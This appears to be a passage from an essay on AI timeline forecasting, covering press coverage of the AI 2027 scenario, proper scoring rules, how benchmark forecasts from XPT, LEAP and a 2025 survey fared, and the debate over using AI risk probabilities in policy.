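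Another participant gave the best defence of the earlier year. He might expect a project to take six months, but the steps he could list would add up to four. The other two months are for delays he can't name in advance. A scenario is a list of steps, so it will usually finish before its author's median. This is a good reason to write the story that way, but an outsider who sees only the finish date can't tell that the author expects delays.

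The two men's medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart at publication. Lifland attributes his changes partly to AI's rapid progress, partly to the model the team was building, and partly to the people he spent time with. Some of this convergence came from evidence that anyone could have used. But someone who saw two experienced forecasters with similar medians in April 2025 should have counted them as fewer than two independent opinions.

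Both medians then moved later, Kokotajlo's by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. In 2026 the group's forecasts moved earlier, and by November its members expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the year in the title.

### How the press reported the revisions

At launch, at least some of the coverage was careful. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called *AI 2027* a "detailed fictional scenario" about what could happen. By January 2026, news stories were treating the scenario as a prediction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, also published in the *Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie wrote that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.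 Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 until April, when he moved it to an earlier date.

The team's correction lists three mistakes by newspapers. Some implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with the new model's output, as the first section described. Several also took the dates on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view, but those dates came from Lifland's settings. In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's mode had moved by about one year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median by about two and a half years.

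The authors accept part of the blame because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. They have since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website. One of them says in the comments on the correction that they wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any error.

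This episode is the most direct evidence about AI dates. The forecasters had published their uncertainty, but journalists at several national newspapers still reduced it to a single year. That doesn't mean the forecasters should have published less. If they had printed "Kokotajlo: mode 2027, median 2028; Lifland: median 2031" under the title, journalists would have found it harder to report a single year in January.

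### The dispute over the title

In December 2025, in the forum thread about Open Philanthropy's timelines, Yudkowsky wrote that he had shaken his head at the title. He thought the authors were "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet" and gaining short-term attention at the expense of more cooperative people. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect.

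Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had asked, and reminded him that they had interviewed him for advice early in the project. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error on his part. Still, the team seems to have had trouble avoiding the year. The options in its survey to choose a name included "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". Even "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which one member now thinks would have been better, was paired with a web address ending in 2027.

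Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the authors. He argued that people who believe timelines are that short should say so loudly and publicly, so that they can stand corrected if nothing happens and others can treat the problem with appropriate urgency. This is a strong argument for publishing a forecast, including for people with long timelines. It is a weaker defence of the title, because the authors had medians of 2028 and 2031. If 2027 passes quietly, readers can't judge how wrong the authors were unless they know how likely the authors thought that was.

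By Alexander's description, it wouldn't have been very surprising in April 2025. The authors gave roughly an 80% chance that events would move more slowly than in the scenario. Suppose a sceptic gave 99%. If the sceptic and the authors had started with equal credibility, a slower outcome would favour the sceptic by only

99% / 80% ≈ 1.2.

Most people who remember the title will probably judge the authors much more harshly than that. If the November forecast fails, it should count more against the authors, because by then they expected a major milestone in 2027.

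### Urgency and lost trust

Naming a year attracts attention. One commenter in the thread thought no other title would have attracted as much, and that the project would do more good than harm as long as readers understood the dangers and found the sequence of events believable. Urgency may be justified even when the forecast is uncertain. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* agreed with Ord that distributions should be wide, but still thought most people should focus on short timelines.

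But urgency that depends on a date may fade once the date passes. Ord expects that some people will consider the whole field discredited when 2027 passes, because so many heard about the scenario as a precise prediction. The critic in the forum discussion feared that the public would remember only that "tech-bro idiots" are always wrong. These are reasonable guesses, but the year hasn't ended yet.

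The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubted that the title "AI 2027" would matter. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody thinks of it as a normal technology, nobody will hold the title against its authors. If it hasn't, he argued, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped them. He is probably right about both cases. But the title could still hurt in a case between them, where AI is plainly on its way to transforming the world but is two years behind the scenario, and opponents of regulation want a reason to dismiss the people who warned about it.

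Leaving out the probability doesn't protect a forecaster from this. Redwood Research found that some of Anthropic's statements about powerful AI by early 2027 sounded like a probability above 50%, while others were less clear. Redwood expects it to be clear by mid-2027 that the prediction was wrong. Anthropic's critics and defenders can then disagree about how confident it was. A forecaster who had published a probability of 30% could at least point out that they had thought the prediction 70% likely to fail.

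### Distress

One forum writer, who doubted that AGI was as near as many people thought, listed "immense mental health costs" among the harms of believing in short timelines. He added that some people had stopped saving money because they didn't expect it to matter. He gave no measurements, so it isn't clear how many people are affected or whether explicit numbers make these harms worse.

Numbers could easily reduce distress in some cases. A person who has heard only "AGI 2027" may be relieved to learn that the scenario's lead author had a later median estimate and gave substantial probability to the decades after 2040. If the forecast is right, some of the fear is reasonable, and people need the information to plan their lives. Neither point excuses a frightening title that suggests more confidence than its authors have.

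### Pressure to sound respectable

Forecasters also react to their audience. In a discussion of Bensinger's survey, one researcher said he had noticed, only after two conversations, that he was unintentionally giving unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years to people he thought would be put off by high ones. Bensinger thought such pressure was common. He wrote that someone who calls a risk improbable but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it probable sounds like a crackpot.

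If this pressure were strong, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. Another participant pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys produced notably lower estimates of AI risk than Bensinger's, so anonymity can't be the main reason his results were high. Pressure can also work in the other direction, since a median of 2045 may be embarrassing in a group where everyone expects AGI within five years. Forecasters can protect themselves by writing down a probability before they know who will read it.

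### Fear of speeding up a race

Some researchers have worried that publishing short timelines brings AGI closer. One person said others had discouraged him from writing a blog post about dates for this reason. Habryka thought that talk of short timelines had influenced research on scaling laws, which describe how AI improves with more computation and data, and that this research had encouraged OpenAI to build larger models. He still thought open discussion did more good than harm.

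Another participant argued that "timelines are short" gives a developer little to work with, while "timelines are short because this method will work" could be dangerous if few people know of the method or take it seriously. On this argument, a bare probability is one of the safest things a forecaster can publish, and the risk comes from publishing the reasons that make a forecast informative. But a date may still affect a race between companies or governments, since a politician who hears that a rival could have AGI in two years can react without knowing how the rival would build it. The participant made such an exception for prominent people who say publicly that a focused project could build AGI today.

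The worry was more justified when few companies were trying to build AGI. In 2026 the largest developers announce that goal, and one more forecaster's median estimate is unlikely to change their plans.

### Rounding without a number

Many of these effects would remain if forecasters stopped giving numbers. In another forum exchange, one commenter argued that the public will hear "AGI is probably near" as "AGI is near", so forecasters should decide which way they want people to round. He preferred that people round to "near", because a false alarm seemed less dangerous to him than false reassurance.

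A second commenter agreed that much of the public would round, but thought it was a mistake to do the rounding for them. The people who can tell "a substantial probability within ten years" from "near" are often the ones a forecaster most needs to convince, and they will notice the overconfidence. He was right, and the press coverage of *AI 2027* supports him. Journalists rounded the forecast to one year, but anyone who doubted the articles could look up the authors' medians and see the mistake. Readers could not have checked the articles this way if the authors had only ever said that AGI was probably near.

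## What can be learned by scoring published predictions

When a forecaster publishes a median, readers can check it against events a few years later. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they created LEAP because people exchange bold claims about AI but rarely turn them into forecasts precise enough to be proven wrong. If people regularly made such precise forecasts, forecasters could find out where they go wrong, and readers could learn whose next forecast deserves attention.

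People who publish forecasts also take a risk that people who stay silent avoid. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit just for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but nobody will be able to score that prediction without a published probability.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule converts a probability and an outcome into a number. The usual measure of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, let *r* be the reported probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

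Brier score = (*r* − *o*)².

A lower score is better. Someone who reports 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who reports 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. In base 2, a forecaster gets 0 for giving that outcome 100%, −1 for 50% and −2 for 25%. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score in how it treats extreme errors. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0% get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 1, but their logarithmic scores are −6.6 and minus infinity.

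Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster's credence is *p* and she reports *r*. Her expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Her report has no effect on the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *r* = *p*. Her expected logarithmic score is

*p* log *r* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *r*).

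This rises with *r* while *r* is below *p* and falls once *r* is above *p*, so her best report is again *p*.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting their credences. If the score were the distance between the report and the outcome, a forecaster with a credence of 60% would expect an error of 0.48 from reporting 60% and only 0.40 from reporting 100%, so she would have reason to exaggerate. Even a proper scoring rule, under which honest reports have the best expected score, encourages honesty only in forecasters who care about their average score. A person who wants to come first among 400 entrants may do better with extreme forecasts, which usually fail but occasionally beat everyone else's.

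### A long timeline, a short timeline and "I don't know"

Suppose that in late 2026 three people divide their probability of when AGI will arrive among four periods. One has a long timeline, another a short one, and the third says "I don't know" and gives every period 25%. The table shows the probability each person gives each period and the logarithmic score they would get if AGI arrived then.

| AGI arrives | Long timeline | "I don't know" | Short timeline |
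|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 5% (−4.32) | 25% (−2.00) | 50% (−1.00) |
| 2030–2036 | 10% (−3.32) | 25% (−2.00) | 25% (−2.00) |
| 2037–2050 | 35% (−1.51) | 25% (−2.00) | 15% (−2.74) |
| After 2050 or never | 50% (−1.00) | 25% (−2.00) | 10% (−3.32) |

Professing ignorance beats the long timeline if AGI arrives before 2037, and beats the short timeline if it hasn't arrived by then. It therefore avoids the worst scores, but in every row at least one of the other two forecasts does as well or better. The long-timeline forecaster wouldn't want to switch to it, because by her own probabilities she expects to score −1.58 on average, and giving each period 25% would lower this to −2.

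The ignorant forecaster's score also depends on how the organiser divides up the future. If the organiser splits the first period into 2027, 2028 and 2029, there are six periods, and a forecaster who treats them equally gives each about 17%. The ignorant forecaster now gives AGI a 50% chance before 2030, the same as the short-timeline forecaster, without having learned anything. Their score on the original first period rises from −2 to −1, and their score on the last period falls to about −2.6. The same problem arises in Chandler's example of years and speeds.

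Someone who refuses to give percentages, as Yudkowsky did in 2021, cannot be scored. Recording a zero for him would be a mistake, because zero is the score of a forecaster who assigned 100% to the correct period. Readers make a similar mistake when they mock a forecaster who was wrong and forget everyone who published nothing.

Readers can start scoring the three forecasters by the end of 2029, well before 2050. The long-timeline forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by then and a 95% chance of not arriving, while the short-timeline forecaster gives each outcome 50%. If AGI hasn't arrived, a reader who had trusted the two equally should trust the long-timeline forecaster 1.9 times as much as the other. If it has, the reader should trust the short-timeline forecaster ten times as much. AGI not arriving by the end of 2029 would therefore be weaker evidence against short timelines than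 its arrival would be against long ones.

### Forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2022

Nobody can score an AGI forecast yet, so researchers have scored forecasts of nearer events, mostly AI's results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The XPT asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 whose answers were known by 2025. Four were about AI's results in tests and contests, including the gold medal that Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

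| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results were not independent, because all of them resulted from faster progress in language models than either group expected. They are closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence.

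The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount. The superforecasters were closer than the experts on both climate questions, and the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. A reader who saw only the four AI results would overestimate the experts' general advantage, though those results are the most relevant to AI timelines.

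Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend algorithm. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark results from AI experts and superforecasters. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both groups underestimated progress so badly that the actual results fell far into the upper tails of their forecast distributions. By the second year the AI experts had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. This is modest evidence that scoring can help people improve, at least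 when they get results every year and follow the field closely.

LEAP's first results are similar. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years early.

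The miss is less significant than it sounds. The problem set keeps changing, so later scores could be lower, although the institute will still settle the question at 33% or more. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of 15 in about one attempt in six. Because the question is about the highest score by any model, one lucky result is enough to settle it.

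Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, possibly because he used a different set of problems. He is a LEAP panelist and checked his own predictions as well as other people's. In 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated intervals and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He blames much of his error on one doubt, about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. This is another reason to treat these misses as results of a single mistake.

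The largest error Todd reports concerns unsolved mathematics. In the ESPAI answers from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Nobody has formally validated it yet, but he adds that AI has since solved hundreds of other open problems. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

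### The survey of AI progress in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Along with a forecast, respondents could give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's posts and newsletter. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which made the group far more bullish than AI researchers in general.

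| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
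| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On benchmarks, these forecasts were much better than the XPT's, but the respondents were forecasting only one year ahead and had seen more of the recent progress. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. Even with the correct figure, the growth rates many of them had in mind would have produced at most about $19 billion.

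The combined FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, but this is also less impressive than it looks because two errors nearly cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

The intervals look well calibrated, since on average about 77% of them contained the outcome. But only about a third of respondents gave valid intervals, and all the intervals for a given question were scored against the same outcome. If the Cybench result had been 65% instead of 82%, nearly all the Cybench intervals might have contained it. The survey therefore tested calibration on only seven outcomes, even though the table draws on hundreds of intervals.

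Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

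### *AI 2027* as graded by its authors

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, with events. It estimates how fast each quantity moved relative to the scenario and concludes that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

They got that figure by grouping the 15 quantitative predictions into categories and combining the categories. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they consider less informative. Their method gave them a lower grade, so they don't seem to have chosen it to make themselves look good.

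The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025, compared with 13 in the story. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

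The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they had no fixed rule for making those judgments. They had imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now think the lead is at most two months. One commenter asked how they could grade this prediction without saying which company is ahead.

The scenario gave a single value for each quantity and no probabilities, so a pace of 65% isn't a Brier or logarithmic score. The slower pace counts against anyone who read the scenario as a central estimate, but much less against its authors, who had always thought events would probably move more slowly.

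The scenario's grade has also changed over time. In early 2026 the authors thought AI's contribution to AI research was behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was contributing when they wrote it. By October, Todd put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. On 5 November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues used that estimate to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

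If METR is right, many careful forecasters' estimates were too low. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so the two ranges meet only at 1.3. The speed-up has done more than any other quantity to change forecasts this year, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check who was right about it, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

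### Short-run accuracy and long-run timelines

Even if the scores were reliable and one forecaster had clearly been better than another at predicting benchmark results a year ahead, a reader would still need a reason to prefer that forecaster's date for AGI.

Epoch AI compared respondents to the 2025 survey who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted faster progress on some benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Their mean scores on the benchmark questions were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, on a scale where higher was better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

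The respondents who gave later dates for HLMI were about right on benchmarks, which undermines an inference in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The post notes that the respondents' median for HLMI was 2030 and that they were about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. The same reasoning would show that HLMI is on track for the later dates too.

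People can agree on benchmark forecasts and still disagree about AGI because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. A crucial difference between their timelines is how much progress towards HLMI they think a rising benchmark score indicates. Scoring their benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement, however many questions they answered.

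The XPT found the same thing with AI risk. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Suppose one theory of AI gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance and another gives each of them 60%. If the first theory is right, about seven of the events should happen. The evidence would then favour it by only

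(0.7 / 0.6)⁷ × (0.3 / 0.4)³ ≈ 1.24.

After ten questions, a reader who had trusted both theories equally would have almost no reason to choose between them.

When the institute divided XPT participants into four groups by their accuracy so far, the groups' views on long-run risks hardly differed, and the correlations between accuracy and each risk estimate were all close to zero. This isn't strong evidence that short-run skill is irrelevant to judging long-run risks, because the accuracy scores included questions on hydrogen and bioweapons, and most participants were so close in accuracy that luck could have decided their order. The experts, who were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, also gave higher probabilities to what happened on the four AI tests. But this compares only two groups, and one underlying surprise produced all four results.

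There is also little evidence about how far ahead forecasting skill reaches. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell what would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is short compared with most AGI timelines.

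Skill may not carry over to a different kind of question either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (19 November 2026) reports that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on traditional questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. Human forecasters may have different weaknesses, but someone who predicts elections well could also be poor at predicting a technology that doesn't exist yet.

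Choosing better questions would help more than asking more of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, along with a search for early indicators of later capabilities. Organisers could ask people with short and long timelines for their probabilities, then keep only the questions on which the two groups differ. For Lifland and Erdil, a question about how much real work AI does inside companies would probably reveal more than one about another benchmark.

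The XPT already includes one question that separates its groups, which asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, readers who had trusted the groups equally should trust the experts nine times as much as the superforecasters. If he doesn't, they should trust the superforecasters only about 9% more than the experts. The question has a clear rule for scoring, but it partly tests whether forecasters can predict what Bostrom will say.

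### What a benchmark result can't settle

Forecasts on a benchmark also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. With AI at 94% on FrontierMath, a forecaster who expects slow progress and one who expects a revolution will both predict a score near 100% next year, so their forecasts no longer distinguish them as they could before 2025. Forecasts on newer benchmarks can distinguish them, but forecasters have very little past data on those benchmarks.

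Organisers can also struggle to establish what a score was. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which made the median forecast look noticeably worse. A major update in July 2025 had also changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about one task in ten relies on live web pages. The RE-Bench result came from one company's model on five of the seven tasks, and other new models might have scored higher. For FrontierMath, respondents saw a starting score of about 25% from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI measured the same model at 18.7%.

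A high rank may therefore show that someone knows the tests well. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible value, apparently because they hadn't considered that there was a limit. A respondent who had read the scoring rules could avoid that mistake without knowing anything more about AI. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they might alarm regulators. This judgement about public relations contributed to the survey's largest error on a benchmark.

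Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks lead forecasters to overestimate what AI can do in practice, because they favour neat tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messy. Using data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, he argues that the tasks AI can complete in practice are far shorter than METR's trend or *AI 2027* suggests. At OpenAI, he says, the length of real tasks completed at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than either predicted. He admits that he has little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. If he is right, a forecaster could have an excellent record of predicting benchmark scores and still be badly wrong about when AI will do a researcher's job.

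### Scoring against other forecasters

If the outcome is decades away, researchers can score each forecast by comparing it with other people's. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* tests this with a simulation and a study of 894 participants, who made forecasts and predicted what others would say. Scores based on agreement with the crowd identified good forecasters more efficiently than scores based on what happened.

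A single outcome is a very noisy guide to skill, so comparing forecasters with the crowd's average can be useful, even though it sounds circular. Suppose the best possible estimate of an event's probability is 70%. One forecaster says 70%, another says 90%, and the crowd's average is 68%. There is a 70% chance that the event happens, and if it does, the forecaster who said 90% gets the better Brier score. The comparison with the crowd favours the forecaster who said 70% whether or not the event happens, and it can be made before the result is known.

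Scoring participants on how well they predict other people's forecasts works only if the crowd is roughly right. XPT participants who were best at this also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. But the crowd had underestimated AI's progress on all four tests, so this result is not a good reason to trust low estimates of AI risk. A score based on agreement can help an organiser find careless or confused participants. It can't reveal a mistake that the careful participants share, and it gives a worse score to anyone who has noticed the mistake. For example, someone who said in 2022 that AI had a 40% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by July 2025 would have had a poor score on that question for three years, and would then have had one of the best scores on it in the tournament.

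## What decision-makers can do with uncertain probabilities

Governments, funders and students choosing a degree have to act before anyone can score forecasts of AGI. Some critics don't mind forecasters publishing probabilities about AI and object only when governments base policy on them.

### The case against extinction probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government, unlike a horse-racing tipster, must justify the probabilities it uses to restrict people's freedom. If it bans the open release of powerful AI models because of a 10% risk of human extinction, it has to explain the 10% to the people and companies who lose by the ban. They look for a way to justify such a figure and don't find one.

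Insurers justify their estimate of a driver's risk with the past accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have proposed several reference classes for extinction by AI, including the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but none bears on whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

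That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of human extinction from AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to tell apart from zero on the published graph.

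A good track record doesn't help much either, because scores barely penalise someone who exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the two answered different questions, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the logarithmic score reliably showed that the first was better. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. That is still far more than any forecaster has answered about rare disasters.

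### What carries over to AI dates

Forecasters of AI timelines have more evidence. METR's measurements resemble the asteroid data, since researchers observe many short tasks that AI can do and extrapolate to tasks that take a person weeks. But no theory links benchmark scores to the arrival of AGI the way physics links an asteroid's size to the damage it does, so the complaint about missing theory still applies to long extrapolations. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts that assume AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, which is one of the assumptions behind Cotra's report.

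The problem with tiny probabilities mostly disappears, because few forecasters now put AGI by 2035 at one in a million. People can also check the forecasts once their dates pass. The demand for an explanation still applies in full, though how good the explanation has to be depends on the policy. A government needs much less to justify a reporting requirement than to justify a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of this. They think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful to governments, and that skill at predicting earlier milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. They worry more about definitions. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exam performance, which they thought gave policymakers very little information.

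Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't replace an estimate of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe once it exists. Someone who wants to restrict AI because it might kill everyone needs both, and capability trends provide evidence only about when AGI will arrive.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman replied to the essay while she was a product manager at Metaculus, a role she disclosed. She had also worked for the institute that ran the XPT. She argues that people make claims about the future with or without numbers, and that "negligible", Narayanan and Kapoor's word for a possible level of risk, means different things to different readers. In her view, numbers make such disagreements visible and let people see who keeps being surprised by AI progress. She regards them as an addition to scenarios and verbal predictions, not a substitute.

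In her main example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They then learn that an AI-enabled cyberattack has shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person had thought such an attack 1% likely and raises their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The second had thought it 80% likely and raises theirs only to 10.2%. Each change reflects how likely that person had thought the attack was.

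The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, already implies a risk of at least

1% × 0.1% = 1 in 100,000,

ten times the original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it helps her argument, since nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said "very unlikely" and then "somewhat less unlikely".

Her evidence that probabilities can guide policy is weaker. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Some newspapers were still saying that Russia wouldn't invade. The forecasts were impressive, but this is one success, chosen by someone who worked for the platform, and the forecasters could track Russian troop movements.

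The two sides mostly answer different questions. Hickman shows that numbers help people discuss a risk, while her opponents deny that a number alone entitles a government to impose costs. Her opponents ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing, and they tell policymakers to ignore surveys that report only the combined answers of many researchers. The main disagreement is over speculative estimates of extinction. Hickman thinks many speculative arguments about a large risk can be more useful for setting priorities than a rigorous estimate of a very unlikely risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think such speculative estimates mislead, because experts turn vague fears into numbers that policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. They cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom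 at only 15%.

### Decision thresholds

A policymaker is less likely to misread a probability after working out which probabilities would change the decision. Suppose a measure costs 1 and would prevent 20% of a loss of 100 if AGI arrives before 2030. It does nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of arrival before 2030, the expected benefit is

*p* × 20% × 100 = 20*p*,

which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 5%. The table applies this to four invented forecasters.

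| Median year for AGI | Chance before 2030 | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 55% | 11 | +10 |
| 2040 | 15% | 3 | +2 |
| 2060 | 7% | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| 2080 | 3% | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The first three have medians up to 31 years apart, yet all of them should support the measure, so their disagreement about dates doesn't affect the decision. A forecaster with an imprecise credence of 10–40% doesn't need to narrow it, because the whole range is above 5%.

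An exact probability matters only near the threshold, and even there a small error does little harm. If the forecaster with the 2060 median buys the measure and the right probability was 3%, she loses 0.4, whereas someone who refuses it when the right probability is 55% gives up 10.

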